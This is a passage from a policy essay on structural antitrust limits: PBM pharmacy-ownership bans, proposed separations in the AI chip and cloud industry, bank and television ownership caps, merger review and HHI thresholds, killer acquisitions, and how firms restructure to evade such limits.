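Arkansas passed the first ban on PBMs owning pharmacies in 2025. As with lumber in 1906, a powerful local industry got an exemption. *Federal judge will decide whether to block state's new pharmacy benefit manager* (Arkansas Advocate, 2025) explains that the law exempts a pharmacy that serves only its owner's employees and their families, which fits Walmart, the state's largest employer, without naming it. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, finding that it probably discriminated against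 companies from other states and conflicted with the military's health insurance programme. An appeals court was due to hear the case in September 2026, according to *Appeals court says Arkansas can enforce dispensing fee rule on PBMs* (DeMillo, 2026). The same article reports that a different appeals court let Arkansas enforce a conduct rule requiring PBMs to pay pharmacies a fair dispensing fee, but the structural ban remains blocked for now.

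Tennessee followed in May 2026 with a law that takes effect in July 2028. Mintz's *State Regulation of PBMs Subject to Robust Legal Challenges* (2026) describes it as a ban on PBMs owning pharmacies, drafted to avoid the problems in Arkansas, but the text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2040* (2026) is narrower. As introduced, the bill barred a PBM from holding any stake in a pharmacy and let officials disregard corporate forms designed to evade the rule. The amended version dropped both provisions and instead forbids a company from owning more than 5% of a pharmacy, a health insurer and a PBM all at once. Under a literal reading, CVS could comply by selling its insurer, Aetna, and keeping both its PBM, Caremark, and its drugstores, the combination that the pharmacists complain about.

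CVS has threatened to close its 134 Tennessee pharmacies rather than give up Caremark, NewsChannel 5's *Gov. Lee signs Tennessee bill banning PBMs from owning pharmacies* reports. CVS, Cigna's Express Scripts and the PBMs' trade association have all sued. PCMA (2026), the association's complaint, argues that integrated companies offer efficiencies and health benefits that independent pharmacies cannot match, and that the independents went to the legislature because they could not compete. Some patients would certainly lose a convenient pharmacy if CVS closed its stores, but closing them would be CVS's choice, since the law gives it more than two years to sell them instead.

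A national law would avoid the charge that one state is favouring its own businesses. On May 13, 2026, members of both parties reintroduced a bill in Congress that would make companies that own insurers or pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) sell their pharmacies, according to NCPA (2026), the independent pharmacists' lobby. Most of the other new laws do not restrict ownership. AP (2026) counts at least a dozen states that passed rules in 2026 on PBMs' fees, payments to pharmacists or disclosure.

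### Chips, clouds and models

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, proposes similar separations between the layers of the AI industry in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The paper's options, none of which is law, include keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models, making large technology firms spin off their cloud businesses, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. They also include barring technology companies from owning energy companies, and private-equity firms from owning utilities.

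Google, for example, has this conflict of interest because it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. When chips are scarce, Google has to decide who gets the next batch, much as a coal railroad had to decide who got the next car. Under the first of the institute's options, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its models.

Separation could do more harm in AI than it did in coal, because Google designs its chips and models to work together, while a coal mine gains little from sharing an owner with a railroad. Cloud companies and chip designers have also paid for much of the growth of independent AI developers. A ban on those investments would remove some awkward shareholders but leave the developers short of money. If the law restricted only ownership, a cloud company could get much of the same control through a long exclusive contract, as the Lackawanna railroad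 did with its coal company.

Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a cloud company. SpaceX leases a data centre to Anthropic. If that made SpaceX a cloud company, it would have to sell either the data centre or its AI laboratory, and other developers would have a reason to leave spare chips idle rather than rent them to a rival.

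## Do fixed numerical limits on size hold?

A cap on size avoids some of these problems of definition. If Congress barred every company from owning more than, say, a fifth of the country's computing power, it would not need to decide whether SpaceX is a cloud company. It would still have to decide what to count and who may make exceptions. American banks have been subject to a size cap since 1994, and American television companies to a series of them since 1941.

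### Ten percent of the deposits

Until 1994, federal law stopped most banks from buying banks in other states. The Riegle-Neal Act lifted that restriction but added two caps. A bank could not buy a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10% of all US deposits or more than 30% of the deposits in a single state. Each state could change or drop its own 30% cap.

Many states repealed their caps. According to ILSR, a group that favours local businesses, 19 states and the District of Columbia had no cap by 2008, including California, Florida and New York. Bank lobbyists often asked for these repeals, and many passed without any mention in the local press. In the ten years to 2008, only Kentucky and New Mexico lowered their caps.

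The national cap has stayed at 10%. No bank was near it in 1994. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, reports in *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) that acquisitions later brought three banks up to the cap. Bank of America exceeded it by buying institutions that the cap did not cover. For example, a bank could buy a savings institution of any size until Congress changed the law in 2010.

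The cap also gave banks a reason to change how they borrowed. A bank with 9.5% of deposits that wanted to buy one with 1% could first replace some of its deposits with loans from investors. It would own as much as before, but investors tend to withdraw their money faster than insured depositors.

Neither cap restricts internal growth. A bank that wins customers from its rivals can grow to 15% or 50%. The council did not expect this to matter much, because big banks had rarely gained much share without buying other banks. But JPMorgan Chase held more than 10% of the country's deposits by early 2023 and was still growing.

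### Ten percent of the liabilities

After the 2008 crisis, Congress added a broader cap in section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act. A financial company may not take over another company if it would end up with more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. This cap also does not limit internal growth.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines "liabilities" unusually here, as an American bank's risk-weighted assets minus its regulatory capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects how likely the borrower is to default.

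Suppose a bank has $1 trillion each of government bonds, home loans and business loans, with risk weights of 0, 50% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $1.5 trillion. If it has $200 billion of capital, its liabilities under section 622 are $1.3 trillion, although it owes $2.8 trillion. If it then swaps half of its business loans for government bonds, its liabilities under section 622 fall to $800 billion, although it still has $3 trillion of assets and owes $2.8 trillion.

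The council considers it an advantage that a bank near the limit can make room for a purchase by taking less risk or raising more capital. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent bank failures. A Brandeisian would like it less, because a bank with $3 trillion of assets can hire the same lobbyists however risky those assets are.

The Federal Reserve calculates and publishes the sector's total liabilities every year. In 2015 the total was $21.63 trillion, so the limit was $2.16 trillion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015). For the year from July 1, 2026, the total is $23.85 trillion, so the limit is about $2.38 trillion, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026). The limit has risen by only a tenth in eleven years, much less than prices have.

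The cap has some gaps. Insurers and securities firms that own no bank are mostly outside it. For a foreign bank, only the American business counts, so a very large foreign bank with a small American branch might be allowed to buy a large American bank, even though the American bank could not have bought the foreign one. The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014) also gives advance consent to small deals, up to $100 million of added liabilities in twelve months.

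### The exemption for failing banks

Both caps exempt the purchase of a failing bank. On May 1, 2023, regulators seized First Republic, a California bank whose depositors had been withdrawing their money for weeks, and sold most of it to JPMorgan the same day. JPMorgan took on about $92 billion of First Republic's deposits. It was already over the deposit cap, so it could not have bought a healthy bank in California.

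The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which ran the sale, generally has to accept the offer that costs its insurance fund least, and it judged that JPMorgan's offer met that test. A slower sale might also have spread the panic to other banks. These are good reasons for an exemption, but the biggest bank can often afford the best offer, and banks tend to fail in groups. JPMorgan had also bought Washington Mutual when it failed in 2008. The exemption therefore lifts the caps in the same years that the industry is consolidating fastest.

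### The cap the Senate rejected

In 2010 two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman, proposed limits on the size of bank groups that would have applied however a group grew. No group could have held more than 10% of insured deposits or had other liabilities above 2% of GDP, which was about $300 billion at the time. Several of the largest banks would have had to shrink. A bank with $700 billion of these other liabilities, for example, would have had to get rid of $400 billion, most likely by selling whole businesses.

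The Obama administration opposed the amendment, and the Senate rejected it 61 to 33. Opponents argued that big companies need big banks and that size is a poor guide to risk. A thousand small banks that all made the same bad property loans could cause a crisis too.

The loss of efficiency might have been small. In most of the studies the council reviewed that used data from before 2000, the cost advantages of size disappeared once a bank had somewhere between $100 million and $25 billion of assets. Some newer studies found advantages even for the largest banks, though often modest ones, and there are too few giant banks to be very sure. The council also conceded that a firm well below 10% could still be big enough to endanger the financial system, which was Brown and Kaufman's complaint about the milder cap.

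### From three stations to 39% of households

Television caps have changed much more often than the bank caps. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that repealed the last television cap, describes their history.

| Year | Most that one owner could have | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
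| 1954 | 7 stations, at least two of them UHF | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching 25% of households | FCC, after Congress blocked its plan to phase out the limit |
| 1996 | Any number of stations, reaching 35% | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% (never took effect) | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% | Congress |

The household limit that the FCC added in 1985 made the cap harder to get around. Under a station count alone, an owner could reach many more households by selling a station in Montana and buying one in Chicago.

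In 2004 Congress capped the share of US households that one owner's television stations could reach at 39%. The owners of CBS and Fox each reached a little under 39% at the time, and Congress picked a figure that let both keep all their stations rather than one derived from a theory of media power.

By 2003, the FCC thought viewers had enough other sources of news and entertainment. It still wanted a cap because it worried about the balance of power between networks and local stations. A network such as CBS owns some of the stations that carry its programmes and relies on independently owned affiliates for the rest. An affiliate can refuse a programme that its town would dislike, but only while the network needs the affiliate.

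### The UHF discount

The cap was also much looser than it looked. Television stations broadcast on two bands, VHF and UHF, and in the analogue era UHF signals did not carry as far. In 1985 the FCC therefore decided to count only half of the households in a UHF station's market:

Counted reach = households in VHF markets + ½ × households in UHF markets

A group that reached 50% of American households, all through UHF stations, counted as reaching 25%. Under the 39% cap, a group could therefore reach 78% of households through UHF stations alone. It could also reach 58% by combining 20% through VHF stations with 38% through UHF stations, which counted as 19%.

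Full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in 2009, and UHF channels turned out to be at least as good as VHF channels for digital signals. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 and restored it in 2017 under a new chairman. So the group with 50% of households would have counted as having 25%, then 50%, then 25% again, without buying or selling any stations.

Companies also kept stations out of the count by putting them in someone else's name. Under a shared-service agreement, a small company holds a station's licence while a large group supplies most of the staff and news and often sells the advertising. Nexstar, the largest owner of American stations, has long run stations this way for Mission Broadcasting. In 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar really controlled Mission's station in New York, the country's largest market, and proposed to fine Nexstar $1.2 million. Such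 agreements have a legitimate use, since two weak stations in a small town may be able to afford only one newsroom between them. But they make a cap depend on judging who is really in control, as the coal railroads' sales companies did.

Until 1996, one owner could generally have no more than 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations nationwide. Congress then abolished the national cap, though it kept local ones, and within about six years Clear Channel grew from some 40 stations to about 1,200. The FCC describes its experience with radio since then as positive, but Clear Channel took on enormous debts and went bankrupt in 2018 under its new name, iHeartMedia.

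### The repeal of the 39% cap

On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to repeal the television cap, with Chairman Brendan Carr in the majority and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissenting (FCC news release, 2026). The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027. According to the FCC's official summary (2026), the agency will now review large deals one by one, asking whether each serves local communities, competition and a variety of viewpoints.

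The draft order argues that networks can now reach viewers through streaming, so limiting the number of stations they own no longer makes them depend on their affiliates. It also calls reach a poor measure of power, because a station "reaches" every household in its market, including those that never watch it. According to the draft, larger station groups could bargain better with the networks and spend more on local programmes. It adds that repeal would not be a radical change, because the UHF discount already allowed a reach of 78%.

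The point about reach is strong, but it supports a better measure, such as a share of actual viewing, at least as well as it supports having no cap. The point about streaming addresses the old worry about networks but not the newer one about large groups of affiliates. Cable and satellite companies pay stations for permission to carry them. A group that owns more stations can threaten to withdraw more of them at once, so it can ask for higher fees, which subscribers may end up paying.

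In their *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania and nine other cable groups complain that the FCC left this problem to its reviews of individual mergers, after FCC staff reviewing mergers had spent months leaving it to general rulemaking. The groups aren't neutral, since their members pay the fees, but this is a serious objection to a promise of careful review.

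The FCC may also have lacked the power to repeal the cap. The agency argues that it can change the cap because Congress told it in 2004 to "modify its rules" to set the figure at 39%, and an agency can later change its own rules. It can also cite a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court called the earlier 35% figure only a "starting point". The FCC had also claimed this power in 2016, under a Democratic majority.

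Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replies that the court relied on a duty to review the cap regularly, a duty Congress removed in 2004. Congress also gave any owner that went over 39% by buying stations two years to get back under it, and barred the FCC from "forbearing" (declining to enforce a statute). Neither provision makes much sense if the FCC could drop the cap whenever it liked, so her reading is the more natural one. Tom DeLay, the Republican leader who helped negotiate the figure, agrees with her that it is binding.

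The courts will decide whether the repeal stands. Butts (2026), in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*, reports that in late November a coalition of unions and nonprofits, including Free Press and the Writers Guild, asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal while it hears their case. Two pay-television trade groups have filed challenges in Washington, according to Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*.

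### Nexstar and Tegna

In March 2026, FCC staff had already waived the 39% limit to approve Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another large station owner. Together the two reach about 80% of American households. Law360's *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal* reports that the appeals court in Washington declined to block the approval.

Antitrust law has been a bigger obstacle. Thirteen states and the satellite company DirecTV sued, and a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar and Tegna to stay separate for now. Nexstar then put three of its own officials on Tegna's board without telling the court. In August the judge ruled that this violated the order (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). An appeals court heard arguments about the order on November 17, and the trial is set for July 2027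 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

A deal can still fail without a cap, but the outcome takes longer to settle. The trial over Nexstar's purchase will begin nearly two years after the company announced it, while a firm 39% limit would have settled the matter almost immediately.

### A number or a judgment

That speed is the main attraction of a bright line. A company, its rivals, its lenders and a judge can each work out whether a deal is legal. But a cap is only as predictable as its definitions, and the UHF discount changed twice in a year.

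Any numerical limit is also somewhat arbitrary. A group at 38% may do more harm than one at 41%, and case-by-case review can in principle tell them apart. But two officials reviewing the same merger may honestly disagree, a problem that a fixed limit avoids. A cap makes the most sense where the harm from size is hard to prove in any single deal, as with political influence, and where blocking a few harmless deals does little damage.

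Companies lobby under both fixed limits and case-by-case review. Broadcasters lobbied for decades to end the television cap, as Winslow (2026) notes, and bankers quietly got rid of many state deposit caps. But a company that wants to change a fixed limit has to change it for its competitors too, while under case-by-case review it can lobby for its own deal alone.

The most serious problem with discretion is that it gives officials leverage over applicants. In September 2025, Carr threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, saying "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours, Nexstar announced that its ABC stations would drop Kimmel's show. Nexstar needed Carr's agency, the FCC, to approve the Tegna deal and relax the cap. The company said it had made the decision alone, without talking to the FCC. That may be true, but a company in its position had a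 strong reason to please Carr without being asked. An expert quoted in Manfredi's *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (2026) warns that the repeal will let Carr shake down broadcasters.

The cap was still in force that September, so a numerical limit gives no protection if an agency can waive it. A cap with an open-ended waiver may be worse than no cap, because every large applicant has to ask the agency for a favour. The bank caps are better designed because Congress listed the exceptions in advance. A bank can't qualify for the main exception by winning favour with officials, since it applies only when the bank being bought is failing.

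Limits on AI agents would also raise the question of who may grant exceptions, and the harder question of what to count. American merger law has tried a compromise in which a high market share creates a presumption against a deal, but the companies may try to rebut it in court. The final decision is then made by a judge, who has no role in renewing licences.

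## Can merger control stop a firm from growing too powerful?

The presumption against high market shares is one part of merger control, in which officials review mergers and judges can forbid them. Officials review most mergers before they close, because a completed merger is hard to undo. Once managers have closed plants, combined sales teams and learned each other's secrets, a judge can't easily restore the old firms. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas, which supplied California, bought a pipeline company that had been trying to sell gas there too. The government sued the same year, but the two businesses did not separate until 1974. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts often declined to unwind even illegal mergers. In 1976 Congress therefore required companies to give notice of large deals and wait before closing them.

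Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To apply this test before a merger happens, a judge has to forecast competition with and without the merger. A predicted 5% price increase means little if the smaller firm was about to go bankrupt anyway, or if new competitors would soon undercut the higher price. The harm must be more than trivial, but Congress never specified how likely or how large it must be.

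### The gap in the 1914 act

The original section 7 covered only purchases of stock, so it did not apply to a company that bought a rival's factories and customer lists directly. A company could also buy a rival's stock and then use its votes to transfer the factories to itself. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not undo such a transfer if the company finished it before the FTC acted. In 1934 the Court extended this rule to a transfer made after the FTC had filed its complaint but before it issued its order.

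Congress closed the gap in 1950 with the Celler-Kefauver Act, which also covered purchases of assets. The act dropped wording that had largely limited section 7 to competition between the buyer and the company it bought, so the law could now clearly apply to a manufacturer that bought a chain of shops. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that both sponsors had emphasized their fear that concentration was driving small businessmen out of the market.

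### Stopping a trend at its start

The courts read the 1950 act as allowing them to stop mergers when a trend towards concentration is just beginning, a doctrine called incipiency. For about a decade they applied it to mergers that would attract little attention today.

| Case | Market | Combined share | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown Shoe* (1962) | Shoes, made nationally and sold city by city | About 4.5% of production; over 5% of sales of some type of shoe in 118 cities | Illegal |
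| *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) | Banking in the Philadelphia area | About 36% of deposits | Illegal |
| *Von's Grocery* (1966) | Groceries in Los Angeles | 7.5% of sales | Illegal |
| *General Dynamics* (1974) | Coal in Illinois | About 22% of production | Legal |

Brown was the country's third-largest shoe seller and Kinney, with more than 350 shops, was the eighth, according to Quimbee's *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States*. In *Brown Shoe Co., Inc. v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court assessed how their merger would affect retail competition in each city of more than 10,000 people where both sold shoes. Their combined share of the women's shoe market was 57% in Dodge City, Kansas, but their share was small in many other cities. The Court reasoned that if it approved a merger that created a 5% share, it might have to approve similar mergers by Brown's competitors, until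 a few chains had most of the trade. It accepted that protecting small shops might sometimes raise prices, because it thought Congress had made that choice.

That kind of inquiry into an industry's history and prospects takes a long trial. A year later, in the Philadelphia case, the Court adopted a shortcut. If a merger would give one firm an undue share of the market and significantly increase concentration, judges should presume the merger is illegal unless the companies clearly show otherwise. The Court did not set a minimum share for the presumption, but it was sure that 30% was enough.

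Von's and Shopping Bag, the third- and sixth-largest grocers in Los Angeles, held far less than 30% of the market. The Court ruled against their merger because the number of grocers with a single store had fallen from 5,365 to 3,818 in eleven years, which it called a "threatening trend toward concentration". Justice Potter Stewart objected that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that "the Government always wins." He also had a good point about the trend, since shoppers with cars had been choosing supermarkets over corner shops, and stopping two supermarket chains from merging would not bring the corner shops back. But a Brandeisian can reply that if the law is meant to stop concentration early, courts have to step in before any firm holds 30%.

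The Court began to retreat from its earlier merger cases in 1974, in *General Dynamics*. United Electric, one of the coal companies in the case, had already committed most of its remaining coal to long-term contracts, so it had little left with which to compete for new customers. Its past production therefore overstated its future strength. The Court did not overrule the earlier cases, but companies could now use other evidence about future competition to rebut a case based on market shares.

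Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has decided very few merger cases, and the enforcers' guidelines have largely filled the gap. Under the first, issued in 1968, the government would ordinarily challenge a merger in a highly concentrated market between two firms with market shares as low as 4% each. The 1982 version, issued under William Baxter, who also settled the Bell case, focused on whether a merger would create market power and used the HHI to screen for it. Cases against small-share mergers, like *Von's*, largely disappeared. Fisher observes in *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines* that the guidelines tend to change with politics, even though the wording of section 7 stays the same.

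### A merger under the HHI test

The thresholds for the highest level of concern have moved up and then back down.

| Guidelines | HHI after the merger | Increase caused by the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 |
| 2023 | Above 1,800, or a merged firm with more than 30% of the market | More than 100 |

If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the sum of squared shares rises by:

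(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Suppose seven firms mill flour in a region. Three have 25%, 20% and 15% of the market and the other four have 10% each, so the index is 1,650. If the firm with 15% buys one with 10%, the index rises by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, to 1,950. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that this merger is illegal. Under the 2010 guidelines, they could have investigated it but would not have presumed it illegal. The merging firms can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that a large bakery is about to open its own mill.

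The 30% test covers some mergers in markets with many small firms. If 69 millers each had 1% of the market, and a miller with 29% bought one with 2%, the index would rise by 116 to only 1,030. The presumption would still apply because the merged firm would have 31%. The agencies rely on the Philadelphia case for this test, but that merger raised the index by roughly 600, so the case gives weak support for a threshold of a 100-point increase.

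A buyer could stay below these thresholds by making many small purchases. If a miller with 20% of the market buys firms with 1% each, the first purchase adds 40 points, and no single purchase adds more than 100 until the miller has over half the market. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes that the 2023 guidelines put more emphasis on serial acquisitions. This emphasis allows the agencies to judge a series of purchases together, which revives part of the incipiency doctrine.

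The 2023 merger guidelines still shape the agencies' reviews in 2026, according to Chambers. Andrew Ferguson kept them in 2025 because he thought they mostly restated earlier guidelines and case law, and that constant rewriting would damage the agencies' credibility (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain*, 2025). In Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026), an FTC lawyer says the guidelines are helping the agency judge AI mergers. But they do not bind judges, and in October 2025 Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) said it was too early to tell how much they would change how courts analyse mergers.

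### From notification to lawsuit

According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), companies may have to report a deal once it is worth $133.9 million. This threshold took effect in February 2026 and rises with national output. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* (2026) explains that a deal worth up to $535.5 million generally needs a filing only if one company has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size does not matter, though some kinds of deal are exempt. The filing fee ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million.

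The companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing. In that time the FTC or the Justice Department can issue a "second request" for many more documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. If the agency still objects, it can ask a federal judge to block the deal. The FTC can also try a merger before its own administrative judge, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the agency now brings its challenges only in federal court.

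In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies issued 41 second requests for information and took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies had not reported. They sued to challenge five. In most of the other cases, the companies settled, changed their plans, or abandoned them. Lawyers advise their clients against deals that would clearly fail review, so these figures do not show that merger control is weak.

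Settlements can also let officials pursue other aims. The FTC let Omnicom buy another advertising group, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion on condition that it would not join others in steering advertising away from publishers because of their politics. This condition does not address the loss of one of the largest ad-buying agencies, though the FTC presented it as a safeguard against collusion, which is a proper antitrust concern.

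Merger reviews have become quicker in 2026. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes a narrower second request that the Justice Department now offers, which lawyers at Paul Weiss consider friendly to business. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) counts nine significant American investigations that ended in the first half of the year, compared with an average of nearly 12 since 2011. State governments have challenged several deals that the federal agencies let through, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026).

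### What happened to prices

A merger retrospective tests the forecast after the merger. Economists compare the prices of the merged firm's products with those of similar products that the merger should have affected less. In 2008, for example, Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, combined their American businesses. The Justice Department allowed it, partly because Coors could save on shipping by using Miller's breweries. The companies did save on shipping, but the economists Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found that prices jumped soon after the merger, both for the merged company's beers and for those of its main rival, Anheuser-Busch. They estimated that prices were 6 to 8% higher than they would have been if the brewers had kept competing independently.

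The economist John Kwoka averaged the results for about 40 mergers and found that prices rose by about 7%. Critics at the FTC replied that the sample was small and that economists tend to study mergers that already look suspicious. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman reduced this problem by studying a broad set of mergers in packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2017. In their 2023 working paper, prices rose by an average of about 1.5%, but the effect varied widely and some mergers lowered prices.

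Together these studies suggest that the agencies have allowed some mergers they should have stopped, but that the typical merger they allow does modest harm to buyers. The studies can't show what would have happened if the mergers that courts blocked had gone through, and they are too imprecise to show whether the threshold should be 1,800 or 2,500.

### Buying a rival to close it

Price studies don't measure the loss of products that never reach the market. Suppose a drug company expects to earn $1 billion from a medicine. A start-up needs to spend $300 million to finish a competing one, which would earn the start-up $400 million and cut the older company's earnings to $450 million. The start-up would finish it, for a profit of $100 million. If the older company owned both medicines, they would earn $1.1 billion together, so finishing the second would mean spending $300 million to gain $100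 million. The older company would do better to buy the start-up and stop the project. It could pay up to $550 million, the earnings it would otherwise lose, and the start-up should accept anything over $100 million.

Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such "killer acquisitions" among more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were about 23% less likely to show further development if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same illness in the same way. The difference was greatest when the buyer had little competition and the patent on its existing drug had years left to run, so it had the most to protect. The economists estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions.

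A buyer might also close an overlapping project because it knows the field and sees that the drug won't work. This does not easily explain the effect of patents and competition, and it does not explain why these deals were unusually common just below the value at which companies had to notify the government.

Thomas Wollmann studied mergers too small to require advance reporting to the government. In 2000 Congress passed a law that more than tripled the main reporting threshold, to $50 million, effective February 2001. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them. Neither change occurred among mergers that companies still had to report. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to small deals too, but officials often don't know about them. Many local markets are small enough that a $20 million purchase can create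 a monopoly.

Edwards Lifesciences, a heart valve maker, shows how close a company can come to buying every rival. It agreed to pay $945 million for JenaValve, which was testing a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A day earlier, it had bought JenaValve's closest competitor, JC Medical, without reporting the purchase. The FTC alleged that Edwards would own the only two companies running clinical trials, and in January 2026 a judge blocked the JenaValve deal. Edwards and the seller of JC Medical later agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC calls the largest penalty ever for failing to make a filing. Nobody proved that Edwards planned to abandon either device, but if the FTC had also missed the JenaValve deal, Edwards would have controlled both.

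### The cost of blocking too much

Strict merger control can prevent mergers that would have helped customers. In January 2024, a judge blocked JetBlue from buying Spirit, a cheaper airline, because he wanted to preserve Spirit's low fares. Spirit filed for bankruptcy ten months later. The merger might have ended badly too, since JetBlue was also losing money and would have borrowed heavily to pay for it. The judge had to guess whether passengers would be better off with or without the merger.

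CTA's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, from the consumer technology trade association, argues that the agencies ignore the benefits of mergers. The association's members want to make acquisitions, but the criticism is reasonable for a merger between a manufacturer and its supplier, which can remove a double markup. It is weaker for a merger between close competitors, where the loss of competition is direct and the savings are often unproven. Europe is moving towards the association's position. In April 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines that make efficiencies "a central pillar of assessment", according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*.

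The second drawback is that merger control can discourage investment in start-ups, because investors usually hope to sell the company to a bigger one. Suppose a start-up costs $40 million to build and has a one-in-ten chance of success. If a dominant firm would pay $500 million for it once it succeeded, the investment would be worth $50 million on average, and somebody would make it. But if the law ruled out that buyer and the next one would pay only $300 million, the average value would fall to $30 million, less than the start-up costs to build, and nobody would invest. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that venture capital investment rose in countries that had made takeovers easier, which suggests that the prospect of a sale does affect investment.

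The case for blocking the deal depends on why the dominant firm would pay the extra $200 million. If it can sell the new product to customers the start-up could never reach, blocking the deal wastes that opportunity. If it is paying to protect its monopoly, its customers are funding the start-up through higher prices, and investors will favour companies that threaten a monopolist just enough to be worth buying. A rule against sales to dominant firms leaves every other buyer free to bid, so it costs investors much less than a general limit on takeovers would.

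### Growth without a purchase

Even if courts decided every merger case correctly, merger control would leave a large gap because it doesn't cover firms that grow without buying others. In the flour market, the miller with 15% could also reach 25% by building a second mill and winning customers from the other six, and Section 7 would not apply. The law treats this growth differently because a firm usually has to offer buyers a better deal to achieve it, and its rivals remain, though smaller, whereas a firm can eliminate a rival by buying it without offering buyers anything better. For a Brandeisian worried about a town's dependence on one mill, this distinction matters less as the miller's share approaches 90%.

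Merger control also does little to limit a firm whose size is spread over many markets. Omnia, the imaginary firm with 5% of each of a hundred markets, could have entered every one by buying a firm already there, without changing any market's HHI. The 1950 act does cover some mergers between firms in different markets, and in 1967 the Supreme Court made Procter & Gamble give up Clorox, a bleach maker it did not compete with. But the government had to argue that the purchase would weaken competition in bleach, not just that Procter & Gamble was becoming too big.

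Blocking a merger may do little to restrain a firm that can grow without acquisitions, such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which supplies processor designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, in a deal first valued at $40 billion. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The suit may have protected those competitors' access to Arm's designs, but it did not limit sales of Nvidia's own chips, and over the next four years Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

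## How do firms get around structural limits?

American companies have restructured to avoid legal limits since before the Sherman Act. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it would pay $17 billion for a "non-exclusive license" to the technology of Groq, an AI chip start-up, and it hired Groq's founder and several other executives. The deal was not formally a merger, but the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia was trying to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

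### From cartel to holding company

After the Civil War, many American firms joined "pools", cartels that set each member's price or output. Courts generally refused to enforce these agreements, so members could cheat. Suppose ten refiners agree to make 1,000 barrels a day each, which raises the profit on a barrel to 50 cents. If one of them secretly makes 1,500 and the price hardly moves, he earns $750 a day instead of $500, and the other nine can't sue him. *Industrial combinations and trusts* argues that critics somewhat overestimated these weaknesses, since pools persisted for decades. Standard Oil, however, wanted a more binding arrangement.

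States generally did not let one corporation own shares in others, but individuals could, so Standard Oil used trustees to hold the shares. It made a first trust agreement in 1879 and a better-known one in January 1882, under which the shareholders of about forty companies gave their shares to nine trustees. In return, the shareholders received certificates that paid them part of the combined profits, so no refiner could gain by undercutting another. Makers of sugar, whiskey and matches soon copied the arrangement, according to Macmillan's *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust*.

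In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust. Standard pretended to comply, as the ABA Journal puts it, by selling 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept. The same men went on running all of them.

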